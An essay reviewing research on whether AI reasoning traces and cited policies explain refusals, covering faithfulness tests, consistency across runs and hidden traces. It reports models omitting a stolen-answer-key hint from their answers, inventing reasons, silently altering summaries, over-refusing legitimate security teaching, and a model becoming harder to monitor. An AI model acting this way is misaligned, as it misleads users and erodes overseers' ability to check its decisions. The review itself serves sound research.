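Someone who reads a trace to check a decision will naturally concentrate on the sentences that seem to carry the argument. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether those are the sentences that affect the outcome. Let *s* be everything the model has written so far and let *a* be the next step. They measured the step's importance as

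*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *V* is the probability that the model will end with the answer it in fact gave, if it continues from *s*, and *Q* is the same probability once it has also written *a*. They estimated both by resampling, with 50 continuations from each point.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first did not change the probability, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised it from about 52 to about 94 percent.

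Only about 2 percent of the steps had a clear effect. Language models that read the traces were poor at identifying those steps, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Du and colleagues then trained models specifically for the task, which did fairly well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer but badly on correct ones. All the main tests used mathematics problems and small models, and the judges were models too, so a human expert might do better. But an expert would have only the same text to read, and in the geometry example it contains few clues about which steps had an effect.

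A step with no measured importance can still be necessary to the argument. If a model is certain to write a line, writing it changes no probabilities, even when the conclusion would not follow without it. "Let's check the policy" might be such a line. The measure is therefore evidence about whether a stated reason made a difference on this occasion, but not about whether the reason is a good one.

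Du and colleagues also used the Scruples stories. They chose 100 in which most readers had blamed the story's author, and told a small reasoning model in the prompt that the author was not in the wrong. The model's agreement with that suggestion rose from 37 to 95 percent, while the share of responses with at least one step that clearly affected the verdict fell from 58 to 15 percent. In most cases the suggestion had determined the verdict before the model began to reason, so even a trace that openly discussed the suggestion would have made no difference.

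### Refusals as easy cases

Many refusals are easy for a safety-trained model, as school mathematics is easy for Gemma. A request for instructions to build a bomb, for example, needs little thought. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) examines how much reasoning contributes to such decisions in four open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

A simple classifier was trained to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using the model's internal state at the first token of its trace. Given one request that the model refused and one that it answered, the classifier identified the refused one 84 to 95 percent of the time. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the model's internal activity but not yet in its text. This information appeared quite suddenly as the model finished reading the prompt.

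Next, Ri and colleagues cut traces off at various points and sampled eight final responses from each point. After a fifth of the reasoning, the responses already agreed with one another almost every time. In many traces, the model appeared to switch between leaning towards refusing and leaning towards helping. In about 74 percent of these apparent switches, at least 95 percent of the sampled responses were already on one side before the switch. When the researchers turned reasoning off, between 70 and 97 percent of requests got the same majority outcome as before. Reasoning made none of the four models better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

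By contrast, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the model varied much less in whether it refused when researchers fixed a particular trace. If the request alone had settled the decision, fixing the trace would have made little difference. This is compatible with Ri and colleagues' result, because their classifier was good but far from perfect and their earliest cut came after a fifth of the reasoning. Some of the decisions may therefore have formed in the opening sentences.

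A small medical experiment also suggests that a model can recognise danger without deciding to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) put a medical model's internal activity into words as the model read each request. Before the model had written anything, signs of concern about safety appeared for 11 of 14 requests that it went on to refuse, all six harmful requests that it went on to answer, and none of 20 harmless ones. The refusal formed only once the model started writing.

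In the case of o1 and the coded message, the trace almost certainly contributed to the refusal, because the model had to decode the letters before it could find anything wrong with the request. Once it had written out that the user wanted to hide from the police, the case was easy, and it mentioned the policy only after that. The decoded sentence might well have been enough to make a model with o1's training refuse, whatever o1 then wrote about the rules.

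Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision isn't a fault in itself, since the right decision may be obvious. A user who asks for a bomb recipe has no grounds for complaint if the model decides at once, and the rule it cites may describe the case perfectly. Early decisions are a problem for people whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones, like the instructor who wants a practice website for students to attack. The model may treat her request as an easy case because of its wording and then cite the rule against cyberattacks. If she responds by explaining that the site is isolated, she may be answering a rule that had little to do with the refusal. Safety training can also change what a model does without leaving a sign in its reasoning. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o altered sensitive claims in documents it was summarising but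 reasoned only about structure or style.

So when a model cites a policy in its trace and refuses a clearly harmful request, the refusal is probably right, but the citation is weak evidence about what caused it. The reasoning can affect the outcome more in borderline cases. People are also most likely to want an explanation in those cases, so they would be worth testing separately.

### Removing the rule

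The most direct test would be to remove the cited rule and see whether the model still refuses. Researchers have done this with guardrail models, which read a policy and a piece of text and judge whether the text breaks the policy. *LPG* (2026) took texts that violated a policy and deleted only the rule that each text violated, which changed the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned in writing first. This is some of the best evidence in favour of traces, because the same model followed the rules more closely when it wrote out its reasoning.

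DynaGuard-8B, a model built for this kind of work, changed its verdict in only 36 percent of cases, although it had been the most accurate of the three with the full policy in place. It may have learned what policies usually forbid and so relied less on the policy it was given. If so, a model that has learned its provider's policy in training might do the same, and correct verdicts would not reveal this.

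Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, changed the strictness of a policy instead. They asked four models to judge records of what AI agents had done, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one that covered the same risks. Between 32 and 71 percent of the verdicts changed, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe, as they should. But rewriting a policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning the identical prompt. For most of the models, moving the exceptions into a section at the front changed the most verdicts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model they tested later, rewriting the policy changed no more verdicts than rerunning the prompt.

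OpenAI runs a related test on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies text according to a policy its user supplies. OpenAI gives the model several policies at once and checks whether it labels each text correctly under all of them. This tests whether the model can follow written policies. All of these experiments put the policy in the prompt, where anyone can edit it.

No published study appears to have run the swap test on the policy a provider trained into its own model. If a rule exists only in the model's parameters, researchers cannot remove it by editing the prompt. A provider could instead use deliberative alignment to train two copies of a model on policies that differ in a single rule. If the copies gave different answers only to requests that the rule covers, and their citations differed on the same requests, that would be strong evidence that the rule decides those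 answers. This test would be expensive, and for a closed model only the provider has the necessary policy, training examples and parameters.

Outsiders can at least ask a model what its rules are and compare its answers with its behaviour. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reports that four models stated the same absolute rule against giving advice on poisoning animals. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between rule and behaviour, they scored between 0.21 and 0.72. The mismatch was greatest on religious persuasion, where the average score was 0.012. Models said they would refuse such requests, but then wrote nearly everything the researchers asked for, including a Facebook post promoting Hinduism.

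## Does the model give the same justification when asked again?

An accountable justification has to apply the same way to like cases, and the easiest way to test this is to submit the same request twice. Unlike a proof, a model's response can vary between runs, so a person who receives a refusal has seen only one of the many responses the model could have written, and resampling can show others.

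A tester has to check whether the model repeats its verdict, whether it repeats its reason, and whether the reason supports the verdict. A model might refuse every time but cite a different rule each time, or it might keep citing the same rule even though that rule doesn't support a refusal.

### Counting agreement between runs

A simple measure is pairwise agreement, the share of all pairs of runs that give the same result. If *n* runs fall into groups of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, it is

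Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1).

Suppose someone submits the same doubtful request ten times, with these results:

| Runs | Verdict | Rule cited |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Refuse | A |
| 2 | Refuse | B |
| 1 | Comply | None |

Ten runs make 45 pairs. Nine of the runs refuse, so 36 pairs have the same verdict, and agreement on the verdict is 36/45, or 0.80. Seven of the refusals are based on rule A and two on rule B, so only 22 pairs (21 for rule A and one for rule B) match on both verdict and rule, and agreement falls to 22/45, or 0.49. In the other 14 pairs of refusals, the two runs use different rules.

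Neither figure measures whether the cited rule applies to the request. If rule A is about weapons and the request is about tax, all seven citations of it are wrong, but the agreement is still 0.49. Somebody has to compare the rule with the request to find the error.

Published figures often can't be compared because researchers count agreement in different ways. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, give the example of a model that favours one party in 14 runs out of 20. They score its stability as 14/20, or 0.70, and classify the question as unstable because the runs were not unanimous. Pairwise agreement for the same runs would be 0.56.

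### How often the verdict changes

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 questions from US appeals in which one judge had dissented, and asked each model every question 20 times. They set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so each model should always have picked the most probable token. Claude 3.5 still gave conflicting answers to 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent. The models are old and the cases were deliberately close, with both sides' arguments summarised equally strongly, so little can be inferred from these figures about routine decisions.

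Whether a model refuses a request can also change when it is asked again. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests got more than one kind of response (refusal, partial help or full help). Responses to requests involving copyright were by far the least stable, and responses to those about self-harm were the most stable. Some of the variation came from the model that classified the responses, which occasionally gave different labels to identical texts.

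Newer models do not always give more consistent verdicts when asked again. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether a reply to an online post was persuasive. Any two of GPT-5.5's three runs agreed in at least 92.8 percent of cases, compared with at least 94.2 percent for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. MiniMax-M2.5 gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 58.5 percent of cases.

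### Rewording the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models to judge who was in the wrong in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members do the same. The models could also blame everyone or no one. When the researchers reran the original text, between 4 and 13 percent of the conflicts got a different verdict in at least one of three runs. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is no more than rerunning the original text might change.

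Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent of verdicts. The retold versions also dropped the forum's vocabulary, which may explain part of the difference. In one story, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 called him "paternalistic", although he had done the same thing in both versions.

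The order of the answer mattered about as much as the point of view. Requiring the models to explain before giving a verdict, instead of afterwards, changed 22.8 percent of their verdicts. A company that moves the explanation to the beginning of the answer may therefore change who gets the blame. Reasoning models also changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the instructions were rearranged. Their traces contained more rechecking in the stories where the verdict was least stable, so frequent rechecking probably indicates a close case.

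*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) also found that some models were less consistent on borderline cases. It asked models which conditions an automatic checker could decide, and varied only the neutral wording around each condition. Claude Opus contradicted itself on 33 percent of borderline conditions and 5 percent of clear ones, and GPT-4o on 44 and 7 percent. The pattern was weaker in other models.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions in the reasons as well as the verdicts. They wrote three versions of each moral scenario, all within a single school of ethics, such as utilitarianism. Gemini models and human annotators translated the responses of three small open models into logical statements, and the researchers compared these in pairs. In the worst case, 78 percent of the pairs contained a contradiction. This figure is probably too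 high as a measure of inconsistency, because the three versions raised slightly different moral tensions and so might deserve different answers. Translation errors would also look like contradictions.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports much higher consistency for five recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each gave the same moral verdict on both wordings in at least 9 of 10 pairs of paraphrases, whether thinking was on or off. Ten pairs are too few to show that newer models are more consistent than older ones, and the test did not compare the models' reasons.

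### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can give the same verdict each time but justify it differently. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), Shergadwala had four models check whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. Each model answered a list of yes-or-no questions and justified each answer, repeating this 90 times at temperature zero. On average, the verdicts agreed more than 99 percent of the time. Shergadwala then grouped the justifications by similarity and calculated the share of runs in the largest group.

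| Question | Runs giving the most common justification |
|---|---|
| Is the review at most 200 words long? | 19% |
| Does the career statement feel action-oriented? | 35% |
| Is the feedback clear and direct? | 59% |
| Does the review include at least two project examples? | 96% |
| Does the review use the required phrase about growth? | 99% |

The low scores have different causes. A model might report 185 words in one run and 192 in another when asked about length. Both counts support the same verdict, but at most one is correct, so the model was making up its evidence. When asked about action, it might quote "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next. Both words may well be in the text, and either is a fair example. Shergadwala's grouping was strict enough to separate 155 from 156, so it probably also separated some justifications that differed only in style.

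*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) found a similar result with a cruder measure. It ran each case three times on two sets of models. The decision stayed the same across all three runs but the wording of the reason changed in 38 percent of model-case pairs in one set and 22 percent in the other. Since any change of wording counted, these figures are upper limits on how often the reason itself changed.

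Nobody seems to have published the combined figure from the ten-run example (how often runs agree on both the verdict and the cited rule) for a commercial model's refusals. A provider could measure it fairly easily by resampling a few thousand borderline requests and recording the rule cited in each trace. Outsiders could do the same wherever the answer itself includes the rule.

### Similar language is not the same rule

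Moral explanations from language models often sound alike, which can look like consistency. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, which asks whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other models assigned each response to one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages are about avoiding punishment and serving oneself, the middle ones about social expectations and rules, and the highest about abstract principles.

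Kasat and colleagues placed 86 percent of the models' responses in the two highest stages of moral reasoning, compared with roughly 20 percent of human adults. The average stage also varied little between problems, ranging from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it.

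Even if the style is as uniform as they report, that doesn't show that the models apply the same rule. A model could appeal to human dignity to defend stealing the drug, and again to condemn stealing food for a starving child. Both responses would score highly, but the model would have given property a different weight each time. Conversely, one rule can produce opposite verdicts, as GenEth's clause on imminent harm did for two drivers.

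Kasat and colleagues also found that the models' reasons and choices were strongly associated overall, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 (0 means no association and 1 means perfect association). But some models, most noticeably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of lower stages. The large reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B had the smallest gaps between reasons and choices.

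This mismatch is the finding closest to the question of fit, but Kohlberg's stages are a poor way to measure it. The stages classify how someone argues, and people at any stage can defend either stealing the drug or not stealing it. The choice therefore has no stage that could conflict with the stage of the reasons. A better test would be whether the principle in the response supports the action it recommends.

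The scoring also has problems. The three judge models gave similar average scores (5.35 to 5.47), but they were trained in a similar way to the models they judged and may have given high scores to phrases that this training favors. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the highest stages resemble what such training rewards. As a partial control, they point to a coding model that had less moral training, but its average stage of 5.33 was higher than GPT-4o's 5.22. They recommend checking the scores against human judgments.

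### Fixing the random seed

A provider could make the model repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. The same input should then produce the same text.

A model often doesn't give the same justification when asked again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme fixed GPT-4o's seed and temperature, and it was still unstable on 43 percent of the questions. Larsen set the temperature to zero and got five identical responses from Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6 percent of requests, compared with 73.4 percent for Llama 3.1. The likely cause is that computers round slightly differently when they add the same numbers in a different order, and a tiny difference can change which token ranks highest.

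Engineers can probably fix that, but perfect repetition would not make the decision any better reasoned. If the provider in the ten-run example picked the seed that produced the one compliant response, every later test would show agreement of 1.0 on a result the model otherwise reaches one time in ten. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his post for deciding a custody case by tossing a coin. If he had written down the result and followed it whenever the parents came back, his ruling would have been perfectly repeatable but still decided by chance.

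Repeatable answers can still be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes three language models that picked genes from statistical results. They gave nearly the same list in every run, but some lists shared no genes with the correct one.

A fixed seed may let an auditor reproduce the response that a particular person received, if the provider records the seed along with the model version and the exact input. But it doesn't ensure that the next person gets the same justification, because describing the same problem in other words produces a different sample.

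### When different reasons are harmless

Two runs that cite different rules may both be right. If a request breaks rules A and B, and either would be enough for a refusal, citing either one gives a true and sufficient reason. Courts, too, often give more than one ground for a decision, for example that a claim was both late and unsupported by evidence.

It can still matter which reason the person receives. Suppose the lender with the 45 percent debt limit also refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than six months. An applicant fails both tests, but the letter she happens to get mentions only her debts. She pays them off, applies again the next month and is refused because of her job. Each letter was accurate, but she needed both reasons to know what to change. Different reasons are harmless if they are all true, each is enough on its own, and the person would do the same thing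 whichever one she received. Otherwise the response should list them all.

A change of reason is more serious when it changes the verdict. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked a legal expert to review pairs of answers in which the same model had favoured opposite parties. The expert found none of the analyses unsound, because the model had only weighed the arguments differently. In one case about commercial speech, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models found that it did in some runs but not in others. Each answer might be judged valid, but the losing party would have lost because of how the model happened to weigh the arguments in that run.

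Reasons can also vary within a single trace. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models work through 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including Kant's ethics of duty, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58 percent of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16 to 18 percent of traces.

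A small shift in emphasis could count as a switch, because the leading theory at a step most often had only about 35 of the 100 points. The prompt also told the models to consider several perspectives at the third step. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, answers matched the benchmarks' labels 60.8 percent of the time when the models reasoned in steps and could use any theory, and 53.4 percent when they had to keep to one. The scoring model found an explicit justification for almost none of the switches, but human annotators judged 94 percent of the switches they reviewed to be logical. A doctor deciding whether to break a patient's confidence should probably think about her duty, the consequences and what a trustworthy doctor would do, and mixing these is a problem only if she picks whichever one supports the answer she wants.

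### Training for self-consistency

Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can't detect that two responses conflict. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should also score responses together. For two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ with outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂, their basic score is

φ = 1[*R*(*x*₁, *x*₂) → *S*(*y*₁, *y*₂)] − 1,

where *R* is a relation between the inputs, *S* is the relation that should then hold between the outputs, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If *R* means "these requests are paraphrases" and *S* means "these answers are equivalent", the model scores 0 when it is consistent and −1 when it gives conflicting answers to the same question. To make justifications consistent, *S* would have to require the same rule as well as the same verdict.

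The proposal also extends to reasoning traces. A developer could change the factor given as decisive in the trace, and reward the model if its answer then changed as the trace implied. This would turn the swap tests that researchers use to measure faithfulness into a training target. For justification, this is the most promising part of the proposal, because it rewards a connection between the reason and the verdict rather than repetition.

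Pres and colleagues discuss several objections. A model can avoid contradicting itself by being useless, for instance by refusing every request under one rule, so they would combine the consistency score with ordinary training for helpfulness. Too much consistency could also make a model rigid where context should matter. If people judge whether an explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour, they may reward explanations that merely sound plausible.

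There is some evidence that consistency training has side effects. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied it to models that had deliberately been given faults. It reduced some faults, such as gaming the reward, but made others worse, especially telling users what they want to hear. They conclude that the training strengthens whatever behaviour is already stable. A model that usually mistakes an instructor's practice website for a real cyberattack might therefore learn to refuse her and cite the same wrong rule every time she asks.

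## How much of the reasoning do deployed products show?

Researchers who study reasoning traces mostly use open-weight models, because anyone who runs such a model can read everything it writes. Providers of the leading commercial models run them on their own servers and decide how much of the trace to send back. In late 2026, customers usually get a summary of the trace or nothing.

### What developers and their users receive

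Most businesses reach these models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive responses. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no API setting returns Claude's original trace. Developers can get a summary written by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 and older models return this summary by default, but newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return it only if the developer asks. Anthropic may also redact parts of the reasoning for safety. Claude may skip reasoning on simple requests, in which case there is nothing to summarise.

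OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, which include GPT-6.2 Astra, describes similar rules. The API never returns the raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary, though some may first have to verify their organisation. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, the API returns only a summary, and only if the developer switches it on. All three companies charge for the full trace.

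The company that builds a product on one of these models also affects how much of the reasoning users see, because it decides whether to request the summary and whether to show it. Suppose a lender uses Claude to assess loan applications and keeps the default setting. Each trace still comes back encrypted, so that the lender's software can return it when the model has to continue its reasoning. The lender may therefore have the full reasoning behind a refusal in its files but be unable to read it.

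Products used to show more of their models' reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a blog post from the time of OpenAI's o3 model, calls Anthropic's policy the most transparent because the company showed Claude's full reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also let users read everything its R1 model wrote, which was so popular that it put pressure on Western companies to do the same. Anthropic has since begun showing less of Claude's reasoning.

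Anyone who runs R1 or another open-weight model can still read its full traces. OpenAI's gpt-oss is one such model, as a user notes in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on the company's developer forum. But when an organisation runs the model, only the organisation gets this access automatically. For example, a lender that runs R1 can read all the reasoning about an applicant and send her only a one-line refusal.

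### Asking the model for its reasons

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, safety classifiers can decline requests to recent Claude models, including requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its answer. Anthropic reports that few of these refusals are mistakes. Developers may still have the model briefly explain its answer, cite its evidence or recap what it did.

The classifiers also decline requests that could help with cyberattacks or biological harm. They can do this before the model has written anything, in which case there is no reasoning trace. The developer receives a category, such as "cyber", and a sentence like "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Some refusals fit none of the named categories, and for these the developer receives neither.

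This is little explanation for the instructor who wants a practice website for her students to attack. She would not learn what in her request triggered the classifier, and Anthropic warns that harmless security work can trigger it. However, the category at least comes from the system that made the decision, whereas a reader can't confirm that a rule cited in a trace influenced the refusal.

### Why providers withhold traces

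One reason companies withhold reasoning traces is to prevent copying. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the output of a stronger one, and traces are especially useful for this because they contain the steps as well as the answer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes distillation on an industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic adds that the resulting models may acquire dangerous capabilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. OpenAI also restricts how developers can reuse its models' hidden reasoning, partly to prevent distillation.

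This is a good reason not to hand out traces in bulk, but a much weaker reason to deny one applicant the reasoning about her own loan, because a rival could learn very little from one trace. However, a provider can't easily tell her apart from a fake account that asks for one trace at a time. A lender with a contract and a verified identity is easier to trust. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes different levels of access along these lines, with full traces for businesses that use models in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and records that regulators of high-risk systems can audit.

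Anthropic also says that giving summaries instead of traces prevents misuse. One danger is that a model deciding whether to explain how to make a poison may write down the recipe before it refuses. That justifies removing the recipe, but it gives little reason to withhold a trace about a loan. Traces can also contain private information, and Anthropic points out that encryption protects it when somebody shares or leaks a transcript. This is a reason to keep a trace from strangers, but not from the person it is about.

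When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning traces, partly so that it could monitor them for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. Monitoring works only if the model writes down whatever it is considering, including things that would embarrass the company. If users could read the traces, OpenAI would want to train the model to keep them presentable, which could hide the warning signs. OpenAI acknowledged that competitive advantage was also a factor. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* later repeated the company's commitment not to train the traces of its most advanced models directly.

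The argument gives a strong reason not to train traces to look good, and a weaker reason to hide them. DeepSeek showed people R1's traces, and OpenAI could have shown o1's with a warning that it had not trained them to look good. But each embarrassing passage in the newspapers would have increased the pressure to do so, and hiding the traces avoids that pressure.

The argument also doesn't fit policy citations well. OpenAI said in 2024 that it could not train policy compliance into the traces. But deliberative alignment fine-tunes models on selected traces, which has already shaped the sentences that cite a rule.

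OpenAI uses the hidden traces internally. Its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, for a model released in September 2026, describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it if it seems to be exceeding its authority. OpenAI also published abridged traces for two of the model's results about prime numbers. It can therefore compare a trace with a decision whenever it likes and choose which traces to publish, while a person who has been refused something sees at most a summary.

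### What a summary does to a justification

When a product shows a summary, one model writes the reasoning and a second model selects from it and rewrites it. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers can't compare them with the full trace. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* notes that no tools existed for checking how faithful a summary is to the full trace.

Errors can enter at either step. Let *t* be the probability that the trace mentions the consideration that decided the answer, and let *k* be the probability that the summary keeps it. If we ignore cases in which the second model supplies the right reason by luck, the summary mentions the deciding consideration with probability

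*t* × *k*.

If *t* were 0.6 and *k* were 0.8, their product would be 0.48, so more than half of the summaries would omit what decided the answer. Researchers can estimate *t* for open-weight models by planting hints. To estimate *k* for a commercial model, they would need the original traces, which the provider withholds.

A summary can also make an argument look better than it was. A second model might reasonably summarise o1's trace about the encoded message by saying that o1 decoded the message, found a request for help with illegal activity and declined under its policy. That summary would be accurate, but it would leave out the weakest step, in which o1 inferred lawbreaking from the user's wish to hide. The user could not object to that inference because he wouldn't know o1 had made it.

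The second model may also add things. OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. According to the summary, the first model thought of adding "just a hint of that charm" of Paris to its answer, but the answer was "The capital of France is Paris." The first model may have considered this and dropped the idea, or the second model may have embellished a very short trace. Either way, the summary sounds like the first model's own account because it is written in the first person.

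Summaries are also awkward to challenge. With Claude, a user who disputes "your second reason" may be referring to a list in the summary, which the model that wrote the trace never receives. Summaries also make resampling harder to interpret, because if two runs produce summaries that cite different rules, a tester can't tell whether the reasoning changed or only the summary did.

### What the trace mentions and the answer leaves out

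OpenAI hid o1's traces but said it would partly make up for this by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. For open-weight models, researchers can measure how much of the reasoning reaches the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares traces with answers for the 12 models and the hints used in *Lie to Me*. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint had suggested. Young searched each trace and answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

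| Where words about the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only the trace | 55.4% |
| Only the answer | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found the hint mentioned in about 33 percent of cases, compared with about 88 percent for someone who also read the traces.

These figures are rough. Words on Young's list such as "source" and "evaluation" can appear in a long trace for other reasons, which would make the traces look more open than they were, while the search would miss a paraphrase of the hint. Some models might also have chosen the wrong answer without any hint. About 6.5 percent of the responses reached a length limit that could have cut off the answer, but Young calculates that this changed the overall rates by at most about 3 percentage points.

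The models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint only in the trace. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19.6 percent of cases, DeepSeek R1 in 23.7 percent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in 93.0 percent and Step-3.5-Flash in 94.7 percent. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned a hint. The kind of hint also mattered. When it was a professor's opinion, the models mentioned it in both the trace and the answer in 58.8 percent of cases. When it came from unauthorised access to the answer key, they mentioned it only in the trace in 62.7 percent. The models may have been more open about the professor's opinion in their answers because deferring to a professor is more respectable than using a stolen answer key.

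Many of these omissions were not deceptive in themselves. Young also read more than 60 cases closely, and in most of those from the models with the highest rates, the answer was a single letter, with no justification that could be false. But GPT-OSS-120B sometimes planned an omission, writing in one trace that it would not say an option was false "to avoid confusion".

Other answers gave reasons that did not appear in the trace. In a question about diabetes, DeepSeek R1's trace included the fact that high blood sugar helps bacteria grow, which supported the correct option. The hint pointed to a different option, about deposits forming on catheters. R1 chose that option and justified it with the claim that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which was nowhere in the trace. R1 had one of the lowest omission rates in the study, so a model that omits relatively little can still invent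 reasons.

Young did not test Claude, but the results suggest that developers, who can still ask Claude for a short explanation, would get a poor substitute for its trace, because that explanation is part of the answer. A good summary of the trace should do better, since it would probably mention a hint that had determined the answer.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

A provider can disclose only the reasoning that its model writes down. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. That week, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance and would make it reveal less of its thinking. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) explained the general worry that models may think faster in a dense internal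 code, or "neuralese", that people can't follow.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) also quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who responded that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". According to Mills's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI disputed The Information's report and denied that Astra's thinking had moved into a hidden layer. The company accepted that the model writes out its reasoning less often, but said it had not intended this.

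OpenAI said in its announcement of Astra that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributed this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. On complex tasks, Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed.

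The dispute is therefore mainly about the cause. A later study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that models reason better without writing when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and after some changes to their architecture. This makes both accounts of Astra plausible. A particular technique could have reduced the written reasoning, but general improvement could also have done so unintentionally. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

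In 2025, Pachocki and researchers from Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, were among about forty people who wrote a paper on monitoring written reasoning. According to TNW, they asked developers to test how easily people can monitor a model, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release it. OpenAI published the decline in how easily people can monitor Astra, and released the model anyway.

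Whether OpenAI intended the change makes little difference to someone who wants the reasons for a decision. If a model decides how to handle a request without writing out any reasoning, showing users the full trace won't help them. Refusals may be among the first decisions affected, because many of them are easy cases.

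## Can an unpublished policy justify a decision?

Even a full and faithful trace may cite a rule that the reader cannot look up. One of the five requirements for an accountable justification is authority, which requires, in part, that people subject to a rule be able to know it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long accounts of how their models should behave, but the models also learn more detailed, unpublished rules.

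### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI released the current version of its public document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the guidance now follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it philosophically and practically similar to the previous version. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't show what the Spec requires in difficult cases. People are most likely to dispute a refusal in those cases.

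The o1 model also learned from other texts. In 2024, OpenAI said its models find relevant passages in the company's "internal policies". The published trace about the encoded request omits the rule, so outsiders can't compare o1's reasoning with it.

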